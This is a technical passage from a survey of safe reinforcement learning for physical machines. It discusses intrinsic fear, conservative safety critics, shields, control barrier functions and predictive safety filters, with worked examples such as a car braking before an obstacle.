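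In Cart-Pole, the learner has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The plain DQN settled at a constant failure rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but with a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear score rose above zero only for the last five moves before a fall, when no action could save the pole. In the good runs, the scores often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that the learner also had a signal for mild danger. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. Replaying the catastrophes more often without a fear model did not improve on the DQN.

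The Atari results are more mixed. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN never scored within the time limit, while the version with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, reward went up but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the learner found strategies that exchange lives for points, which any finite penalty, including intrinsic fear, permits.

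Their theorems bound lost reward, not catastrophes, so they don't rule out the Seaquest result. If the best policy spends at most a given fraction of its time in danger states, adding a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λ times that fraction. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with λ = 40, a policy that spends 1% of its time in danger states could lose 0.4 per step, a large share of what it can earn.

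The premise that a good policy rarely enters danger states also fits driving badly. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. If a car makes ten decisions a second and the radius is 20 steps, it is in a danger state whenever it could crash within two seconds. On a two-lane road, even a good driver enters such a state each time an oncoming car passes.

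### Conservative safety critics

Intrinsic fear changes what the learner optimises, but it doesn't check an action before the machine carries it out. A safety critic, which is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to failure, can be used for this check. But the critic has little data on actions the learner has rarely tried, and an estimate that is too low can let a fatal action through. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate the chance of failure.

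Their critic, Q_C, learns from a signal that is 1 when a failure ends the episode and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

α (E_data[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C]) + ½ E[(Q_C − target)²]

The squared term fits the danger estimates to recorded outcomes, as in ordinary Q-learning. The α term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. An action that the policy would choose but that is rare in the record therefore gets a higher estimate than it would from the recorded outcomes alone. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this term from conservative Q-learning, which learns from fixed data sets and deliberately underestimates reward. They reversed the sign so that the estimates would overstate danger.

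Training then repeats four steps:

1. Set a threshold τ = (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round.
2. In each state, draw an action from the policy and execute it if Q_C ≤ τ. Otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.
3. If no action passes, execute the one with the lowest estimate anyway.
4. Update the critic, and then update the policy with a Lagrangian weight on estimated risk and a limit on how far the policy may move.

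The fallback in step 3 can be active for whole rounds. Suppose the limit is 0.03 and the policy failed in 10% of episodes in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, the threshold becomes 0.01 × (0.03 − 0.10) = −0.0007. If the critic outputs valid probabilities, every action exceeds this threshold, and at every step the machine carries out whichever of the 100 candidates has the lowest estimated risk. The threshold therefore stops filtering actions whenever the policy fails more often than the limit allows. Picking the lowest estimate still reduces risk if the critic ranks the actions correctly, but it cannot prevent a crash when all 100 candidates lead to one.

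Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car had to get through a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in another task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared it with four baselines:

- CPO, the constrained algorithm from the previous section
- TRPO with no safety measures
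- TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure
- a safety critic made of 20 networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, adapted from an earlier method called Leave No Trace

The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its rewards were similar or better. CPO and the 20-network critic also eventually came close to zero failures per episode, so much of the advantage came from reaching that level sooner. These results come from four random starts per method.

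Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with the limit at zero, a fair number of failures occurred, mostly early in training when the critic was inaccurate. Failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. At ten decisions a second, that would be up to seven hours of driving.

### Testing the critic's theorems

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after every policy update. With high probability,

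P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. As in CPO's bound, δ limits the policy change per update and ε is the largest cost advantage, the most that a single action of the new policy could change expected failures.

The last term is the same as CPO's. With the settings used in these experiments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is again about 1,400 times ε, so this term alone would make the bound useless unless ε were tiny.

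This bound differs from CPO's by including the overestimate, Δ, which enters as −100Δ and could cancel the large term if Δ were at least 14 times ε. Nobody knows ε before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst case, which they put at 2, making the required overestimate more than 28. But they cap the critic's output at 1, so an average overestimate of 28 is impossible. If ε were only 0.001, an overestimate of 0.014 would be enough, but confirming such a small ε would mean checking every state.

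The proof also assumes that every executed action has passed the threshold, which is untrue whenever the fallback picks the action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training for this reason. They also cannot simply raise the critic's overestimate of risk until the bound holds, because then no action would pass the threshold.

Another of their theorems bounds the total number of failures. If the limit χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over training, the total after T steps grows no faster than √T times a constant that depends on the number of states and actions. The proof drops the 1,400ε term by assuming that the overestimate cancels it, so this bound depends on the same condition. The constant is also infinite for a robot with continuous states.

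Even where the theorem holds and the failure rate goes to zero, failures can continue forever. Suppose a robot fails 10 times in its first 10,000 steps and its total number of failures then grows with the square root of time. It will have failed 100 times after a million steps and 1,000 times after 100 million. The average failure rate drops from one in 1,000 steps to one in 100,000, but the total keeps growing without limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the theorem to mean that training converges to a policy with no failures, though training may never reach a point after which the policy stops failing.

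### The two-button argument

Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that a learner cannot avoid all failures if it starts from scratch and receives only a failure signal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to permanently high reward, another leads to permanently low reward, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

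The same problem can take the form of a machine with two identical-looking buttons, A and B. One button starts the job and the other destroys the machine. In one possible world A is fatal, and in another B is. The argument needs five premises:

1. Nothing the machine can observe before a failure differs between the two worlds.
2. What happens with one action reveals nothing about any other action.
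3. The machine has no earlier data and no model of the buttons.
4. It has to press one of them, because no known safe action does the job.
5. It has nobody to ask.

Under these premises, the machine must behave the same way in both worlds until its first press. Let p be the probability that it presses A first. It destroys itself with probability p in the world where A is fatal, and with probability 1 − p in the world where B is. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the machine has a 50% or greater chance of destroying itself. This holds for every learning algorithm, regardless of the size of its network or the length of its training. If the job involves ten such pairs of buttons, and a separate coin toss decides which button in each pair is fatal, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

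The argument rules out a guarantee of avoiding failure, but "must fail" is a little too strong, because a particular learner may happen to press the right button every time. That learner's safety critic would have been trained only on zeros, so it would have no basis for distinguishing a safe button from a fatal one.

Avoiding untried actions doesn't solve the problem if the agent has to get the job done. Plaut and colleagues point out that an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that when a machine's dynamics are unknown, the result of any action is uncertain, so every interaction is a form of exploration and may end in catastrophe.

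Few real machines satisfy all five premises. A car, for example, has sensors that detect a wall before impact, and its engineers know a good deal about how its brakes work. Every method of avoiding failures during learning requires at least one premise to be false.

### Warnings and smoothness

The easiest assumption to drop is that failures come without warning. In the maze task, the car failed only after spending 25 steps in traps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues first withheld this count from the critic, then repeated the test with a signal for every step in a trap. Their method had fewer failures than the baselines in both tests, and they describe the second setting as strictly easier.

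A warning helps only if it comes while escape is still possible, as the short fear radius in Cart-Pole showed. Some dangers come without warning. For example, a car that runs a red light at an empty junction gets no graded signal that anything is wrong. Even when there is a warning, it can support a guarantee only if there is a limit on how fast danger can increase, because otherwise the agent might go from a mild warning to a crash in one step.

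Smoothness assumptions supply such a limit. The Mars rover of Murali and colleagues could enter new ground because the safety of the ground changed at no more than a known rate per metre. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole policies. It assumes that the next state and the cost change only gradually with the state and the action, that the unknown dynamics belong to a family of smooth functions of limited complexity, and that the noise follows a bell curve.

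One method fits the data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a margin of error. For each candidate policy, it calculates the highest expected cost under any dynamics within those margins, and it rules out policies for which this cost exceeds the budget. It runs the remaining policy that passes through the most uncertain situations. The new data narrow the margins, so more policies qualify in the next episode. After a fixed number of episodes, the method stops collecting information for its own sake and maximises reward.

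A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. In tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole, their method incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the margins of error incurred costs, though it earned more reward afterwards.

Smoothness alone wouldn't protect the machine with two buttons from failure. If one button has proved safe and its neighbour is known to behave almost identically, the machine can try the neighbour, but smoothness doesn't help it choose a safe first button. This is why As and colleagues also assume a starting set of policies known to be safe, an assumption they call crucial.

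The assumption of gradual change is also restrictive. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact violates it, so to apply the theorem to collisions, a designer has to use a smoother measure, such as closeness to an obstacle.

Gaussian processes also scale poorly to camera images. For image-based tasks, As and colleagues replaced them with several neural networks and used the disagreement between the networks as the margin of error. Networks with random initial weights cannot usefully predict danger, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. After this warm-up, it broke the cost limit far less than the methods they compared it with. In a real car, the warm-up would have to take place somewhere a crash does no harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also criticises methods of this general type for often tightening their constraints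 so much that they become overly cautious.

### Earlier data and simulators

A record of earlier presses gives the machine some information about the buttons before it starts. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the critic 1,000 recorded steps from the car maze, each labeled by whether the car was inside a trap. This data significantly reduced the number of failures, and their method benefited more from it than the baselines did.

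*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from an initial data set and learns a filter that keeps the system within the region its model can predict with confidence. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. The 50% reduction from conservative critics was measured on different tasks and against different baselines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

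When a system learns from existing data, some of the failures have already happened during data collection. Someone had to enter the traps, or recognise them from outside, before anyone could label them. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning entirely from recorded data adds no new falls, but that collecting the data involved failures, and that the policy can only be as good as the range of situations in the data allows.

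In a simulator, the learner can press both buttons without causing a real failure. What it learns applies to the real system only if the simulated buttons work like the real ones, so Wendl and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the simulation differs from reality. They train a cautious policy in the simulator and then let a less cautious one learn on the real system.

Before each action, their method adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. The new policy trains inside a learned model of the car, where each takeover ends the episode and yields only the reward expected from the cautious policy. The new policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers where a better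 route is available within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled compared with the cautious policy, while the measured cost stayed within its limit throughout learning. This is some of the strongest evidence that a physical machine can improve by trial and error without exceeding its safety limit. However, the proof covers only expected cost, and it requires the cautious policy to be safe under every model of the car that the initial knowledge allows.

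### Recovery policies

The cautious policy of Wendl and colleagues is one controller that is safe from the start. Another is a recovery policy, which takes over when the machine gets into difficulty and returns it to a normal state. Recovery RL, a 2021 method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, switches to the recovery policy when a safety critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues instead use a safe region for walking robots, defined by body height and tilt. The learning policy acts inside the region. When the robot leaves it, the recovery policy takes over until the robot is back near its upright pose. The region starts small and grows during training.

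Takeovers complicate learning because the recorded steps come from two policies. An algorithm such as PPO would treat the recovery policy's actions as if the learning policy had chosen them, which biases the policy update. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that using only the steps inside the region to calculate the update removes this bias. They also add a term that trains the learning policy to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries.

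They tested the method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Ant, a four-legged robot with a weak recovery policy; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives the number of falls in a full training run, averaged over ten random starts. The Recovery RL row shows their own adaptation of Recovery RL to PPO.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
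|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety measures | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO, with equal or higher reward. The constrained methods did as well on HalfCheetah without a recovery policy. On Ant, CPO had as few falls as SafeExplorer but less than half the reward. On Go1, CPO did much worse than plain PPO, ending up at 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05.

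The comparison leaves out the falls from training the recovery policies. When Daneshmand and colleagues count all of those falls against a single run, the reductions shrink to factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. On Ant, that implies about 18,000 falls before the main training began. Reusing the recovery policy would spread those falls over several runs, and an engineer could also design a recovery controller from a physical model instead of training one.

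A recovery policy has to be good enough to help. On Ant, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, recovery policies below the required standard led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before learning starts. They claim only to reduce falls, and agree that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

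### Asking for help

A learner can also ask someone who knows which button is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. Asking at every step would be safe if the mentor is safe, but the agent would never learn to work alone. They therefore want the share of steps on which the agent asks to fall to zero over time.

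The agent needs a way to decide when it can act without asking the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice carries over between similar situations: if the agent uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the chance of catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two. They prove that this assumption isn't enough in general, because in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

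However, if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the algorithm brings both the rate of questions and the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's own towards zero as the time horizon grows. This guarantee is much stronger than the square-root bound for conservative critics, which allows the total number of failures to grow without limit. But the agent is only about as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance also approaches about 1%.

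Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an unfamiliar environment that never resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions to the mentor become rare, but convergence can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe the situation, the bound on total lost reward after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, halving the bound on average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

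The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues give a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle as an example of a mentor. A driver might need two seconds to take over, and at 50 km/h the car travels 28 metres in that time, so it would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation at least that far ahead.

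## How a hard guarantee is built

A hard guarantee requires prior knowledge of what the system's actions can do. Engineers supply a model of every state that each action could lead to, and use it to work out which actions leave the system a way to avoid failure. A safety filter then blocks all other actions. The guarantee holds even if the policy behind the filter is an untrained network that acts at random, because the proof depends only on the model and the filter.

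### The safe set and the induction

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give exact definitions. Let F be the set of failure states, such as those in which a car touches an obstacle. A safe set Ω contains no failure states, and from every state in Ω at least one action leads only to states in Ω. The permitted actions in a state s are

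A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow s under action a lies in Ω }

A state "can follow" if its probability is above zero, however small.

The proof is the same induction that Krasowski and colleagues use for verified actions. If the system is in Ω at step t, at least one permitted action exists. The system takes one, and every state that can follow is in Ω, so the system is still in Ω at step t + 1. A system that starts in Ω therefore never leaves it, and Ω contains no failures. The proof holds for any number of steps, so the guarantee doesn't weaken over a long drive, whereas a limit on the risk per step does. If a failure could happen between two decisions, the check has to cover that time too.

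Many sets of states fit the definition of a safe set. If nothing else on the road moves, the states in which the car stands still form one, but a car that has to stay in that set cannot drive. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, so there is a largest one, which Oh and colleagues call Ω*. A state outside Ω* may not be a failure yet, but no policy can rule out a failure from there.

### A car approaching an obstacle

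Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 31 metres ahead. It chooses an acceleration every 0.5 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, so the safe set is every combination of distance d and speed v where v²/10 ≤ d. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop and has 31, so it starts inside the set.

For each proposed action, the filter adds the distance the car would cover in the next half second to the braking distance it would need afterwards.

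| Proposed action | Distance in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total needed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 7.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 30.0 m | Yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 7.75 m | 16 m/s | 25.6 m | 33.35 m | No |

A filter that only checked for collisions in the next half second would allow the acceleration, because the car would still be 23.25 metres from the obstacle after that half second. But the car would then need 25.6 metres to stop, so even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s.

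If the car coasts, it ends up 23.5 metres from the obstacle and needs 22.5 metres to stop. Coasting again before braking would take 30 metres, so the filter now allows only braking at about 4.3 m/s² or harder. Full braking is allowed in every state in the set, as the induction requires, because each metre travelled under full braking shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre. With full braking from here, the car stops one metre short of the obstacle if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the obstacle does not move.

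### Working backwards through a finite model

A simple formula describes the safe set for this car, but most systems have none. If a model has finitely many states, a computer can find the safe set by working backwards from the failure states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning. They started from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never collide before reaching the goal", and computed a filter, called a shield, that enforces them.

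Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, describe the computation as a game between the agent and its environment:

1. Mark every failure state as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

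The states left over form the largest safe set, and the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In the review's main example, a delivery drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. In one cell the drone can fly north or east, but the wind could blow it into the same building either way, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't crashed yet. Further rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, then three.

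The number of states is the main obstacle. A safety model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Reachability and barrier functions

Positions and speeds are continuous, so a finite model of a car is always an approximation. Reachability analysis works with the continuous states directly. It gives each state a value V(s), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from there on if it acts as well as possible and the environment behaves as badly as possible. If g(s) is the margin now, such as the distance to the obstacle, then

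V(s) = min( g(s), max over actions a of the lowest V(s′) that can follow )

The largest safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V = d − v²/10. At the start, V is 8.5 metres, the gap that would remain if the car immediately braked fully.

Engineers usually solve this equation on a grid, but Oh and colleagues say this doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, six dimensions require a trillion points. A neural network can approximate V for much larger systems, but its errors invalidate the proof. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns safety and the task together from data, without known safe actions. Its proofs cover both staying in the safe set and reaching the best performance inside it. The two-button argument still applies to a learner that starts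 without known safe actions, so the guarantee cannot extend to the trial and error before the safe set is known.

A control barrier function replaces the yes-or-no check with a speed limit near the edge of the safe set. The function h is zero at the edge and positive inside, and the filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The system must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall at all. For the car, with h = d − v²/10, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1), where a is the acceleration. At 31 metres, the car must brake at 2.2 m/s² or harder if α = 1 per second, but may accelerate at up to 0.67 m/s² if α = 2 per second. A larger α lets the policy get closer to the edge before the filter intervenes.

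The condition assumes that the filter checks the action continuously. If the car holds 0.67 m/s² for a full half second, it needs 31.09 metres, 9 centimetres more than it has. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a sufficiently fast control rate before they extend the guarantee to a digital controller. They also note that finding and verifying a valid h becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, and that the resulting safe sets are often too small.

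### Keeping a fallback manoeuvre ready

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action, respects all constraints and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. It needs only this small set in advance, not the whole safe set. If it finds a plan, the machine carries out the proposed action and stores the rest of the plan as a fallback. Otherwise, the machine takes the next action from the last stored plan.

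For the car at 31 metres, "coast, then brake for three seconds" is a valid plan that stops it after 30 metres. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the car follows its stored plan instead, because no valid plan begins that way.

The induction now applies to plans. After each step, the rest of a valid plan is still valid, and when the plan runs out, the machine is in the small safe set and can stay there. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It comes from model predictive control (MPC), a standard method that plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger used it to filter the actions of a learning controller in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018).

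The guarantee depends on the small set at the end of the plan, and standing still can't always serve as that set. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that such sets are often hard to construct for complex systems, and that planners that try only a finite sample of plans generally lack the guarantee. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lets planners place the safety condition at points other than the end of the plan, and adds a procedure for aborting safely when planning fails. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, this approach produced fewer constraint violations than existing methods.

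Yun and colleagues use a learned backup policy. They first work out a small safe region around a resting state. A simple controller provably keeps the system inside this region. They then train the backup policy to reach the region quickly from elsewhere. During operation, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated path avoids all failures and reaches the region within a fixed time. The filter permits only actions that keep such a path available.

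With this method, nobody has to verify the backup network, which is the step where most learned certificates fail. If the network is bad, its simulated paths don't arrive, and the safe set shrinks but stays safe. In simulations of a vehicle keeping its lane and a quadrotor flying loops, Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and better performance than all their baselines. The quadrotor has ten state variables, far more than a grid can handle. Their theorem assumes that the simulated dynamics match the real ones exactly.

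Other work addresses machines whose dynamics or constraints nobody has written down. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds predictive filters on learned neural models, because the usual physical equations or Gaussian processes limit which systems such filters can protect. *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a filter that plans a way back to states the machine has already visited safely. This filter performed nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge of what is safe.

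In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use an MPC model to compute, before training starts, all the combinations of state and action that satisfy the constraints. During training, the filter moves each of the learner's actions onto that set. They tested this on a physical machine, where the learner explored safely and training converged stably. However, the machine has only one degree of freedom, and computing every safe combination in advance gets much harder with each additional degree of freedom.

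### Shields that allow some risk

A filter that plans for the worst case may block nearly every action. A delivery drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for such cases. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield calculates the probability of failure within a set number of steps after an action, assuming that the agent then acts as safely as it can. It permits the action if this probability is at most ε.

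That assumption lets risk build up. Suppose ε is 0.1, and in every state the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails 8% of the time. The shield permits B because the agent could take A from then on. If B goes well, the calculation starts over and the shield permits B again. If the agent takes B four times in a row, with the shield permitting it each time, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

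Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shielded policy can therefore miss the stated limit. They still prefer this rule to one that keeps count of earlier risks, because the latter is hard to compute and blocks actions over risks that turned out well.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can avoid this conflict. A simple example illustrates the idea of their proof. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the limit on the total probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal door in the left room and the safe door in the right room just meets the limit, and so does the opposite policy. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow the fatal door in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that takes the fatal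 door whichever room the agent enters, so the agent always dies. This happens because the shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other one.

With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because any action that could lead to unavoidable failure is unacceptable in every policy. Shields with absolute guarantees can therefore be both safe and as permissive as possible.

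Heck and colleagues then build shields that do respect the total limit. One is built by assuming the worst about every path the agent didn't take, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that an ordinary worst-case shield allows. A better version selects which risks to accept using records of earlier situations and actions. It is significantly more permissive and keeps the guarantee, but it can need a very large number of records.

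### A left turn with a certainty of 0.9999

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) gives an early driving example, in which a simulated car has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car, or both. The simulated car can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. The other car mostly follows simple traffic rules, with some random variation in its acceleration.

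Dividing positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s gave 204 states for the learner's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. For every combination of these states and every action, a program then calculated the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision. The filter permitted only actions for which this probability was above 0.9999. A deep Q-network learned to drive by choosing among the permitted actions.

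All three road users together have about 23 million combinations. To save computation, Bouton and colleagues solved the problem once for the pedestrian and once for the other car, and permitted only actions that passed both checks. If no action passed both, the autonomous car braked hard, which they say is always safe in this scenario.

They ran 10,000 simulations. The table gives the collision rate and, in brackets, the average number of time steps to finish the turn.

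| Driver | Pedestrian only | Other car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% (41.8) | 2.18% (26.6) | 3.62% (42.1) |
| Learner, no filter | 0.63% (22.7) | 0.20% (14.8) | 0.96% (22.2) |
| Learner with filter | 0% (17.2) | 0% (22.4) | 0% (28.5) |
| Random actions with filter | 0% (77.1) | 0% (76.3) | 0% (87.3) |

In the last row, a driver that picked permitted actions at random also had no collisions, so the safety came from the filter and not from learning. Learning cut the average time by at least two thirds. Tuning the collision penalty could not achieve the same result for the unfiltered learner. With a large enough penalty, the car stayed where it was.

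Bouton and colleagues present the figure of 0.9999 as guaranteed for the trained policy, but their filter judges each action by assuming that the safest possible driving follows, so small risks can add up here too. If each of 28 decisions carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk for the whole turn would be about 1 in 360. The grid is another approximation, and they suggest a stricter threshold to compensate. The absence of collisions is good evidence that the actual risk in this simulation was low, but a policy that crashed once in 10,000 turns on average would also complete 10,000 turns without a crash 37% of the time.

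### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Filters can enforce the same safe set in different ways, and the choice affects how well the policy learns.

Masking removes the blocked actions before the policy chooses. If the car at 31 metres can choose from accelerations of 2, 0, −2 and −5 m/s², the filter removes 2 m/s² and the policy picks from the other three. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Masking works better with a short list of actions than with a continuous range.

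Replacing lets the policy propose any action and overwrites the proposal if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but the learner can credit rewards to the wrong action. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating and the filter brakes instead, the learner may record the result as the reward for accelerating. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the machine actually took. The choice of substitute also affects how well the machine performs its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that existing shields commonly pick a random safe action or a fixed fallback, without regard to later performance. Their shield simulates the safe options and updates the learner's estimates with the results.

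Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. At 31 metres, the highest acceleration that passes the half-second check is about 0.6 m/s², so a proposal of 2 m/s² becomes 0.6. This changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible, but proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all have the same effect and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When gentle braking would be best, a policy that proposes 3 m/s² earns no more reward for lowering its proposal to 2, even though 2 is closer to the best action.

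Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training a policy with a projection filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner sees only the results of its proposed actions. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy network, so training calculates how changes in the proposed action affect the final action. For an unsafe proposal, however, this calculated effect is zero in the direction that leads back to the safe set. With the first method, a perfect estimate of future reward would also be flat in that direction, but errors in a real estimate can leave a slope for the policy to follow.

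They prove that the best achievable performance is the same either way, and that for one common class of algorithms with random policies, the training updates are also identical. With deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the policy did clearly worse on three of four simulated tasks (balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles), and some runs never converged. It did slightly better on the fourth task, balancing a pendulum.

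The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. The policy can learn from this penalty which proposals are further from safe. With suitable penalties, training through the filter matched or beat the alternative on every task. The weight of the penalty still needs tuning, and large weights sometimes hurt performance badly on the pendulum. With the filter in place, though, a badly chosen weight lowers performance without causing crashes.

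*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) avoids aliasing by mapping each policy output to a different feasible action. The policy outputs a point in a fixed range, and the mapping stretches that range to cover the actions feasible in the current state. For the car, outputs from −1 to 1 would cover accelerations from −5 to 0.6 m/s², so an output of 0 would mean braking at 2.2 m/s².

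In their system, the policy chooses a target for an MPC planner, which computes the movements. The system learned simulated table tennis with an eight-jointed robot arm faster than existing combinations of reinforcement learning and MPC, and its final play was better. The mapping alone guarantees only that the planner can find a solution now. A guarantee that it always will also requires the plan to end in a safe set, as in any predictive filter.

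### Verifying a finished policy

Engineers can also train a policy by any method and then try to prove it safe, instead of filtering its actions. This protects deployment but not training, because the proof comes after any crashes during learning. If the proof fails, they have to change the policy and start again. A filter works from the first step of training, and engineers can reuse it for other tasks as long as the machine's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

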